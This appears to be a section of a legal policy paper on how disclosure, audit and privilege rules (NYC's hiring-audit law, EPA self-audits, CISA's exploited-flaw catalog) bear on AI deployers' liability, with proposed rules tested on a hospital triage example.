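In the economic models, companies weigh the cost of a bad test result against the chance that someone else will find the problem. Companies have faced the same trade-off under several American laws. New York City orders employers to test their hiring software and publish the results. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cuts fines for companies that report their own violations. Other rules keep some test results away from juries. The evidence on these laws is uneven because researchers can count the results companies disclose but not the tests they never run or never mention.

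### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking that law. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant's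 lawyer can read the published summary.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the fall of 2023 to see how many complied. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each site, about as long as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit, or about 5%.

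That figure does not measure compliance, because the employer largely decides whether the law covers it. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person's conclusion. Two employers can therefore buy the same product and have different duties because their recruiters use it differently. When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them, which may have been true for some. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has classified its software as exempt, or has hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

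The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and these companies may use different software from employers of warehouse or restaurant staff. The students missed two audits that the emails turned up, so they may have missed others.

Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that employers had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer in the New York study had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it stopped using the software.

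Wright and colleagues explain this by comparing penalties. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and they argue that a discrimination case can cost much more. The settlement they cite, for software that rejected older applicants, was smaller, at $365,000. Their conclusion is still plausible, because an employer would compare likely costs, not maximum ones. For more than a year after the law took effect, nobody outside the city government knew of any enforcement action under it, so the expected fine for silence was close to zero.

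Another employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described the same reaction at other companies, even without enforcement. It is hard to say whether applicants benefited, because no law makes an employer publish the impact ratios of its human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the software.

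### What the published audits showed

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The first published results, from a smaller study by Wright and colleagues, had looked more reassuring, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8.

The two figures are compatible because the reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios fall below 0.8 at random, about half of reports that long will include at least one. The second figure also shows that many employers published an unflattering number, so hiding bad results cannot fully explain the missing audits.

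A more serious problem is that the audits often could not have detected bias. About 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 women had applied without stating their sex. If the software rejected all 50, the women's success rate would be 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If it passed all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under this deliberately extreme assumption. The share was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

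Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not show how the software treats people. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same product, so a company's audit can include few or none of its own hiring decisions. A hospital would make the same mistake if it treated the average of several hospitals' results as a test of its own sepsis alert.

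Compliance also declined. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report from 2024. Some employers posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Someone trying to prove what an employer knew in the earlier year would need the erased version.

### Enforcement against the companies that published

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.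 Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that conducts these audits and so have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. The city had therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that published nothing.

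The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look for violators without first receiving a complaint, and said it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. Few applicants can tell what software rejected them, so enforcement based on complaints mostly puts employers that post their audits online at risk.

That may be changing. The department's commissioner, Sam Levine, ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it sued Rite Aid. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools, chatbots and pricing software they use. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having lawyers review their existing audits under privilege. An employer that did this would still publish an audit to comply with the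 law, but could keep any problems the lawyers found in it confidential.

### Environmental audits and the threat of inspection

The EPA has tried rewarding companies for finding their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company that discovers a violation through regular self-auditing can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It must report the violation within 21 days, usually correct it within 60, and take steps to prevent another. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and violations that the company found through monitoring that the law already required.

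In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), the economist Sarah Stafford used federal records of inspections and disclosures to study how facilities reported their own hazardous waste violations. Facilities that were inspected often were more likely to report themselves. Reporting made them less likely to be inspected afterward, and the benefit was greater for facilities with poor records. Stafford warned that a company could exploit this by reporting something to keep inspectors away.

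Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) reached a similar conclusion by matching disclosures under the Audit Policy with facilities' enforcement histories. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the government had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In a 2011 study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This supports the policy, but the improvement may also reflect better-run facilities being more willing to disclose, and statistical controls can only partly separate the two explanations.

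*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported themselves with those that the EPA found, and the self-reported ones were typically minor. Companies may have reported paperwork violations and fixed or concealed the rest, or their audits may have been better at finding paperwork violations. Either way, the number of disclosures is weak evidence of whether companies are finding their worst problems.

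Starting with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 states went further than the EPA by passing laws that kept environmental audits out of court, gave immunity to companies that disclosed violations, or both. An audit privilege typically covers the report but not the underlying facts or any data that the law requires a company to collect, and a company can lose the privilege if it fails to fix what it found. The EPA opposed these privileges because they encourage secrecy, and promised instead not to ask for audit reports routinely.

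### Investigations after a cyberattack

Companies that suffer a cyberattack have no special privilege for their investigations, so their lawyers try to use ordinary legal protections. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither covers a report that the company would have commissioned anyway for business reasons.

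Two data breach cases showed lawyers when a company can keep its own investigation confidential. After its 2013 breach, Target ran two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a federal judge let it withhold most of the material from the second. Capital One was less careful. It already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant when hackers stole its customers' data in 2019, and its lawyers then hired Mandiant for much the same work. Mandiant's report went to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. In 2020 a court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing.

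In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods describe the effects of such rulings, based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers may hire an investigator who doesn't know the client's network, because a familiar one looks like an ordinary supplier. Lawyers may also limit investigators' direct contact with the client's technical staff, restrict who can read the findings, and tell investigators not to recommend improvements. Some investigations end without a written report.

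Each of these steps is a reasonable way to protect the privilege, but it makes the investigation less useful for preventing another attack. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, or whether companies that investigate this way suffer more attacks afterward. But the interviewees included lawyers who do this work and had little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

### Four protections and their price

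Other rules protect testing more directly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act let a lender withhold the results of some tests for discrimination from regulators and applicants who accuse it of violating those acts. The usual example is sending "mystery shoppers" of different races to ask for the same loan. The lender loses this privilege if it uses the results to defend itself, or if the test shows that it probably broke the law and it doesn't take appropriate corrective action.

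The privilege covers only tests for discrimination that create new information. A bank would probably qualify if it invented pairs of loan applications that differed only in details suggesting the applicant's race and ran them through its credit-scoring model. An analysis of the bank's past decisions might be more informative, but it would not qualify because the data come from existing files. A test of whether a chatbot misquotes interest rates would not qualify either, because it isn't a test for discrimination. Lenders have had the privilege since 1996, but researchers have studied its effect on how much they test far less than they have studied the EPA's policy.

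Medicine has a broader protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to a *patient safety organization*, a body listed by the federal government that studies reports from many hospitals. Material that the hospital assembles for this purpose is privileged in almost all lawsuits. The privilege also restricts the hospital, which generally needs the consent of every provider the material identifies before using it in its own defense. In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organization. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future errors, but the survey recorded hospitals' opinions and did not measure injuries.

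Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied in some form, an injured person cannot use a fix the company made after an accident to prove that the company was careless or its product defective. The court in Hamm reasoned that Aesthetify's later word filter showed how easily it could have prevented the false answers. An American plaintiff could make that argument only to rebut a company's claim that no fix was possible. The rule doesn't protect a fix made before the injury. If the hospital group fixed its assistant after one patient's injury and a second patient was hurt later, the second patient could use the fix as evidence. Many courts also hold that the rule does not cover the tests a company ran to find out what went wrong, which leaves the company with less protection for studying a failure than for fixing it.

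The fourth protection is attorney-client privilege, which companies can use for red-teaming as they do after cyberattacks. A lawyer commissions the test to advise the company on its legal risks and receives the results in confidence. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects communications, not the facts communicated. A bank's engineers would still have to answer truthfully if a plaintiff's lawyer asked whether its chatbot misquotes rates in French. To tell a jury how thoroughly it had tested, the bank would normally have to give up the privilege.

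| Protection | What it keeps from plaintiffs | What they can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-lending self-tests | The results and analysis of a qualifying test | Loan files, and the fact, scope and method of the test |
| Patient Safety Act | Material assembled for a patient safety organization | Medical records, records kept for other purposes, and what staff saw |
| Rule 407 | Later repairs, as proof of fault | Later repairs, as proof that a disputed fix was possible; in many courts, the investigation |
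| Lawyer's privilege and work product | Confidential legal communications and material prepared for litigation | The underlying facts, and reports made for ordinary business reasons |
| EPA Audit Policy | Nothing, since it only reduces government fines | Whatever the company disclosed |

None of these protections prevents a patient from using a published finding, which the company did not write. They matter to constructive knowledge because they determine whether the company's response to the finding can be used against it.

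### What carries over to companies that use AI

A company that can escape a duty by describing its software as one factor among several has a reason to describe it that way. Colorado's new act covers software that "materially influences" a decision, and California's regulations exempt decisions with enough human involvement, so what happened in New York may happen in both states. Ordinary negligence law is less vulnerable to this problem because a court decides afterward how much the company relied on the software.

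The EPA's results are harder to transfer to AI. Companies disclosed violations to the agency when they had reason to expect an inspection, and few companies that deploy AI do. Brundage and colleagues note that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. If nobody is likely to discover a failure, a smaller penalty for disclosing it gives a company little reason to do so. Banks and hospitals are partial exceptions because, unlike a shop with a chatbot on its website, they already receive visits from examiners and accreditors, who could ask what they have tested.

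A published finding can supply some of that pressure, but only for harms that victims can notice. New York's department checked only companies with published audits, which illustrates a risk of basing a rule on documents. If deployers that record their tests are the easiest to sue, while those that record nothing are never examined, the rule will punish the wrong companies.

The cybersecurity evidence applies almost entirely to AI, since any company can hire a lawyer and red-team reports raise the same legal issues as breach reports. Secrecy may do even more damage with AI, because the people who need the results are scattered. In the hospital group, if a lawyer kept a test confidential, the nurses might not learn which messages to reread.

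Insurers could counter that tendency. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major AI claims. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from malpractice claims and developed practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. Because those claims were already closed, hospitals and doctors had little left to lose by sharing them. AI insurers could do the same without any new privilege, but they would need years to accumulate enough claims, and the software in the oldest ones would be out of date.

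Medical reporting relies on institutions that most companies deploying AI lack, including organizations that receive the reports and a professional habit of making them. The hospital group could already use this system. If the group compared old messages in English and Spanish for a patient safety organization, the patient's lawyer probably couldn't obtain the comparison. But the lawyer could still obtain the messages, the rankings and the software's logs, and an expert could repeat the comparison in days.

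A privilege for AI test results would therefore often do little harm to plaintiffs, as long as the system that made the error still exists. If the vendor has replaced the model and the group has deleted its logs, the confidential comparison may be the only record of how the assistant handled Spanish messages on the day the patient wrote.

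## How could a rule on deployers' knowledge be written?

Rules about test records determine what an injured patient can show a jury, but not when a company counts as knowing what others have published. Proposals that bear on that question range from leaving it to each jury to holding companies liable regardless of what they knew. Most were written with AI developers in mind, and the proposals work differently when applied to a hospital or a bank.

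### Negligence, case by case

A patient can already use a published finding as evidence of what a careful hospital would have known. Some scholars would keep this approach and adjust it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* proposes that when an autonomous agent injures someone, judges decide by category whether the defendant owed a duty, without asking whether the particular harm was foreseeable. Breach and proximate cause would still depend on the facts of each case. Ramakrishnan would add a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which lets an injured person prove a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying what went wrong inside it.

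Deciding negligence case by case lets a jury give a shaky evaluation little weight or expect less of a small clinic. But a company learns what the law required only after someone is hurt. A compliance officer who wonders how often to search for evaluations may not get an answer until a verdict years later, and the next jury may disagree. Judges did develop a clear expectation for lawyers who cite invented cases, but they had hundreds of decisions about the same error. A fault in one triage model might lead to a single trial, or none if the hospital settles.

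Perrier would treat negligence as a failure of the company's whole system for finding things out, so that less depends on a single missed document. One such failure would be having no process for discovering that a diagnostic model trained mostly on one demographic group works badly for others. A jury could assess the company's process without asking whether anyone there would have opened a particular report, but it would still have to decide how good the process must be.

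### A presumption of knowledge

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a court accepts until the other side disproves it. Rane's two presumptions are that AI is unpredictable and that it is unsuited to dangerous decisions. Developers would do most of the rebutting, but companies that buy AI would have duties too. Rane imagines hiring software that has learned to reject student athletes and applicants from one zip code. The buyer would have to make sure its recruiters did not assume the software had human judgment. It could train them, use the software only as a first filter, or have a person review the same applications.

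*Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (2025) proposes that courts presume that an advanced AI system is biased and flawed if it is opaque and used for consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining how the system reaches its decisions.

Under presumptions this broad, a hospital with triage software would have to rebut them in every case, even if nobody had published anything about the software. Rane also accepts that developers with trade secrets may show their test data and code only to trusted third parties, so the hospital might have to defend itself with a test it could not inspect.

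A narrower presumption would cover knowledge alone. If a patient proved that a published finding described the failure in the model the hospital was using, the hospital would have to prove that a reasonable search would have missed it. The patient would still have to prove breach, causation and injury. This shift is sensible because only the hospital knows which models it runs and when it searched. The main danger is that a flawed evaluation could trigger the presumption. A two-doctor clinic might then have to hire an expert to explain why the study deserved no attention, and settling could be cheaper. Judges could reduce that danger by requiring the patient to show first that the evaluation's method was sound.

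### An official list with deadlines

A government body could instead publish a list of confirmed failure modes and treat every deployer as knowing an entry once a grace period had passed. There is a working model in software security. Since 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalog of software flaws that attackers have actually used. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalog, a flaw must meet three conditions:

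1. It has a number in the public system for identifying software flaws.
2. Reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it.
3. There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

CISA adds a flaw to its list within 24 hours of learning that attackers have used it, and gives each entry a due date. Under the 2021 directive, federal agencies normally had two weeks to fix a new flaw and six months to fix one numbered before 2021. An agency that could not apply the fix in time had to take the product off its network. CISA granted no waivers, and removed an entry only if the vendor's update did more damage than the flaw. But SecurityWeek reported that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

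CISA (2026) replaced the directive in June with one that sets deadlines by risk. Agencies consider whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control the attack would give them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw with the most dangerous combination of these factors, and must also check whether someone has already broken in (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). They can sometimes leave a low-risk flaw until the system's next major upgrade. They must meet the new timelines in every case from about December 7, 2026. The catalog already includes some very short deadlines, such as those for two flaws that the agency listed on October 23 and wanted fixed by October 26 (Ferris, 2026, *CISA*).

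The catalog's great advantage is that it is short. When CISA wrote its guidance on the 2021 directive, the national database held more than 160,000 flaws, and attackers had used fewer than 4% of them. In early December 2026 the catalog had 1,814 entries with due dates, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. An organization can automatically compare a list of that size with its own software. CISA has since gone further and stopped publishing its weekly bulletin of vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). Because the catalog is so short, a hospital would have little basis for complaining that it cannot read everything.

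AI failures would have trouble meeting all three conditions. They have no shared numbering system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that most record only the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the model's version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Evidence is also harder to gather. A break-in often leaves traces, but a message that software ranked too low looks like any other. There may also be no update to install, so the remedy would often be a precaution, such as having a person reread certain messages.

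Lists also lag behind the failures they record. CISA found that 42% of the flaws attackers used came under attack on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. An AI failure can likewise hurt people long before an official confirms it. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein points out that CISA's new guidance does not deal with flaws that attackers use before CISA adds them to its catalog, or with flaws that have no patch. If a company could defend itself by showing that a failure was not listed, it would have a reason to ignore its own staff's complaints until an official acted. A better rule would let a listing establish notice but also allow other proof of it.

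Even a listed flaw may not matter to a particular organization. Sunil Gottumukkala, who heads a security company, told Mascellino that knowing attackers use a flaw is half the job and "the other half is whether it matters in your environment." Another executive, Denis Calderone, asked who would make sure that agencies assess their risks instead of ticking a box.

CISA's catalog does not make private companies liable. CISA (2021) only recommended that they follow it. But official lists tend to be applied beyond the organizations they were written for. FedRAMP (2026), the program that vets cloud services for federal agencies, announced that it would make new rules on flaws mandatory by December 7 to match CISA's directive. Wiley Rein warned that people may misread CISA's deadlines, which it called "bordering on unrealistic", as a schedule for every organization. In the same way, an AI list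 written for government agencies could come to define reasonable care for small clinics without anyone having considered whether the clinics could keep up.

### Notice from the developer

If developers had a duty to tell their customers about failure modes, deployers would have much less searching to do. Most arguments about constructive knowledge would also be unnecessary, since a company that has received a specific warning can hardly say the problem was hard to find. Perez proposes a related right for deployers to see the validation and testing documents that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to compile for the authorities.

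The duty would need to cover outsiders' findings as well as the developer's own. Longpre and colleagues found that organizations that receive a report of an AI flaw currently do not share it by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to tell each of them. With their FLARE-AI system, a researcher fills in one form to produce a standard report that can be sent to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centers that would route reports to subscribers, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model. Deployers could subscribe too, if they knew which model their software used.

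That condition is the weak point, because a model's developer often has no dealings with the final user. In the triage case, the developer's customer is the vendor, and the hospital group would not get the warning unless the vendor had to pass it on. CISA faced the same problem with flawed components inside other companies' products, and advised contacting the company that sold the finished product.

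To keep developers from shifting liability with vague warnings, a notice should count only if it identifies the affected versions, describes when the failure occurs and sets out what the customer should do in the meantime.

### A safe harbor for companies that test

A safe harbor would protect a deployer from some or all liability if it tested its system, monitored it and acted on the results. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, uses "carrot" for this kind of bargain, which offers immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure.

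The most detailed version is for developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers who volunteer for a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect these developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

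Extending this bargain to deployers would be a bigger concession than offering it to developers. Ball's proposal would protect developers from claims over what somebody else did with the model. A hospital sued over a misranked message would have used the software itself, as intended, so a safe harbor would excuse the hospital's own conduct, and an injured patient might recover nothing.

Ball observes that developers change their models almost weekly, so certificates can also go out of date. Some mean little from the start, like the New York hiring audit that used random scores. To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. Their proposal for safe harbors is much narrower than Ball's. It would protect good-faith safety research and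 auditing only if auditors follow best practices, and would be designed to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

The entry requirements for a safe harbor are difficult to set. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. A strict safe harbor would protect few companies at first, while a lenient one would protect many that had learned little about their systems. The choice would matter less if companies that met the requirements received a smaller reward, such as protection from punitive damages or a presumption of reasonable care that the patient could rebut.

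### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a deployer is liable whatever it knew. Hacker (2022) would reserve this for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Systems that inevitably disappoint some people by ranking or rejecting them, such as credit scoring, would face only rebuttable presumptions. A hospital's triage assistant is hard to classify by that test, because it is medical AI but also ranks people, so someone will always be placed last.

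Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, takes the regulation of medical products as a model, partly because lawsuits and regulation inform each other there. But product liability mainly covers makers and sellers, so a hospital that only uses AI software would usually still face a claim based on fault. Under the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, however, a court could hold a deployer liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer, though a claim against an insolvent company may be worth little.

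In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability can penalize vendors for adding safety measures. Suppose a vendor adds a rule meant to move every message about chest pain to the top of the queue. Each time the rule misses such a message, it fails to do what the vendor intended, so the miss counts as a malfunction for which the vendor must pay. A vendor that never added the rule has no such malfunction to pay for. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

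Deployers would face a similar problem. Suppose nurses working alone misplace 300 of every 10,000 urgent messages and an AI assistant misplaces 100. Under strict liability for AI, the hospital would pay for the harm from all 100. If it used only nurses, it would pay only for mistakes that a jury found careless, perhaps 50 of the 300. The hospital would therefore save money by dropping the assistant, even though 200 more urgent messages would be misplaced.

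Haykel's third option, the "net", is a no-fault fund that compensates victims quickly without blaming anyone. It would help patients who cannot prove carelessness, but it would give hospitals little reason to look for failures unless their contributions to the fund rose with the harm they caused.

### Choosing the words

Much of the difference between these designs is in their details. A legislature could, for example, adopt this rule: "A deployer is presumed to know of a failure mode if, more than 60 days before the injury, a qualifying report described that failure mode in a model that the deployer's system uses."

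The definition of "qualifying report" determines which sources count. Regulators' findings, developers' documents and outside evaluations with a repeatable method are reasonable candidates, but general disclaimers are not. News stories are better treated as a reason to look further. CISA treats a vendor's own security advisory as accurate. When it learns of an attack from the press or an academic paper, it checks the original source and leaves the flaw out if it has doubts.

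Legislators would also have to decide whether an outside evaluation should count before anyone confirms it. If only the developer could confirm a finding, it could keep the finding from counting by saying nothing. If a second research team had to repeat the test, hospitals could have ignored the first outside study of Epic's sepsis model. But if every evaluation counted, deployers would also have to deal with mistaken ones. One compromise is to require a deployer to check its own system after an unconfirmed finding, without treating it as knowing that the finding was true.

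Even with a good filter on sources, large organizations would have a lot to read. A hospital group may use dozens of AI products, each built on one or more models. Language models can now do much of the searching, which makes the workload a weaker excuse than it was a few years ago. Somebody still has to judge which findings apply, and to do that they need an accurate list of the models in use.

The phrase "a model that the deployer's system uses" determines how closely a finding must match the deployer's system. It covers the triage assistant, although the evaluators tested only the underlying model. It leaves open whether a finding still counts after the developer updates that model. If every update canceled earlier findings, customers of a developer that updates weekly would almost never be held to know of a failure. But if findings never lapsed, deployers would have to answer for failures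 that developers had fixed years before. The rule could instead apply a finding to new versions for a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless a retest showed that the problem was gone.

Sixty days may be too long for one precaution and too short for another. CISA's new directive varies the deadline with the danger, and an AI rule could do the same, based on how badly people could be hurt, whether a person checks each output, and how often the failure is likely to recur. It could also set separate deadlines for the immediate precaution and the lasting solution. A hospital might have a week to start rereading Spanish messages and three months to test the assistant. CISA requires agencies to disconnect what they cannot fix, and a milder equivalent for the hospital would be to take Spanish messages out of the automatic queue.

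The sample sentence treats all companies alike. Exempting small ones would be simple but would leave their patients and customers with less protection. It might be fairer to presume that small firms know only what a developer, vendor or regulator has sent them or put on an official list, and to require large firms and those that built their own systems to search published evaluations as well. No company, whatever its size, could ignore a warning it had received.

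The word "presumed" divides the burden of proof between the patient and the deployer. The patient would have to prove that the report existed, qualified and covered the model. The deployer could then rebut the presumption by proving that a reasonable search would have missed the report, for example because the vendor had refused to name the model. Without "presumed", even a hospital that had searched every month and missed an obscure report would be treated as knowing about it.

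The sentence does not mention test records, and a company that feared its own results might respond to a published finding by not testing. Legislators could forbid a patient to use the results of a prompt, good-faith test as proof that the company knew of the failure. The company would lose this protection if it then did nothing about the results, and the protection would never cover the messages, rankings and logs themselves. Unlike the privileges for fair-lending tests and patient safety work, it could apply to any AI failure. It would weaken some injured people's cases, because the company's own test is often the best evidence, but a company that acted on its results would seldom be the worst offender.

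### The hospital group under four rules

In the triage case, much depends on the rule. The hospital group did not react to the evaluation in the four months before the injury, while a second group accepted the vendor's test, found the problem, and had nurses reread every Spanish message.

| Rule | The hospital group | The group that tested and acted |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, case by case | A jury weighs the evaluation, the nurse's complaint and the refused test. Either side could win. | Probably wins, though perhaps only after a trial |
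| Presumption after 60 days | Counts as knowing, unless it proves that a reasonable search would have missed the evaluation | Already knew, and can show that it responded with care |
| Official list, 60 days' grace | Depends on how quickly officials confirmed the finding | Already knew, and acted without waiting for the list |
| Safe harbor | Does not qualify, so ordinary negligence applies | Qualifies, and may avoid a trial |

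The presumption hurts the hospital group most, because it has no record of any search and one of its own analysts had read the evaluation. Its best defense would be that the vendor had concealed which model the assistant used. That would explain why the group had not connected the evaluation with its software, but not why it refused a free chance to check.

Under the list, the result depends on whether and when officials confirm the finding. If they took 30 days, the grace period ended on day 90 and the group counts as knowing. If they took 90 days, it ended on day 150, a month after the injury. If they would not list an evaluation that no one had repeated, the grace period never began. The patient would then have to rely on ordinary negligence law, under which the nurse's complaint still matters.

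The safe harbor changes nothing for a hospital group that never tested. It matters most to a patient of the second group whose message a tired nurse overlooked. With full immunity, that patient would get nothing. If the court only presumed that the group had taken care, the patient could still win by showing, for example, that one nurse had to reread 300 messages in a shift.

The fixed periods would matter more if the injury had happened three weeks after the evaluation appeared, because neither the presumption nor the list would have taken effect. A jury in an ordinary negligence case could still find the group careless if the nurse had already complained and the vendor had offered the test.
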